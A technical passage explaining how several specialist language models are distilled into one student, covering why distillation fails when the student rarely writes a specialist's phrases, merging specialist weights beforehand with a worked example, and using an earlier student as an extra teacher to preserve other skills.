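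Distillation can also work poorly when the student's initial behavior is too different from its teachers'. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model with five subjects, *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that distillation recovered the skill of a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning. Distillation did less well with specialists in medicine and tool use, which had been trained to imitate written examples. One likely cause is that the student gets feedback mainly on what it already tends to write. If it gives a probability of one in a thousand to a phrase that a specialist uses often, it will rarely write the phrase and so will rarely get the feedback that would reinforce it.

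The remedy is to merge the specialists' weights before distillation begins:

θ(student) = θ(base) + Σ αᵢ · (θᵢ − θ(base))

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model and 1.4 and 0.8 in two specialists, and both have αᵢ = 0.5, the student starts at 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. This is possible because all the specialists started from the same network. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also merges and then distills, using five specialists that work with images as well as text. The merged model's main purpose is to write answers that the specialists can usefully correct, so it doesn't have to be good at everything.

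The student may also lose skills that none of the specialists teach. *Branch and Consolidate* reports that Nvidia's developers dealt with this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as an additional teacher. On prompts outside every specialist's subject, the student learns to keep answering as it did before.
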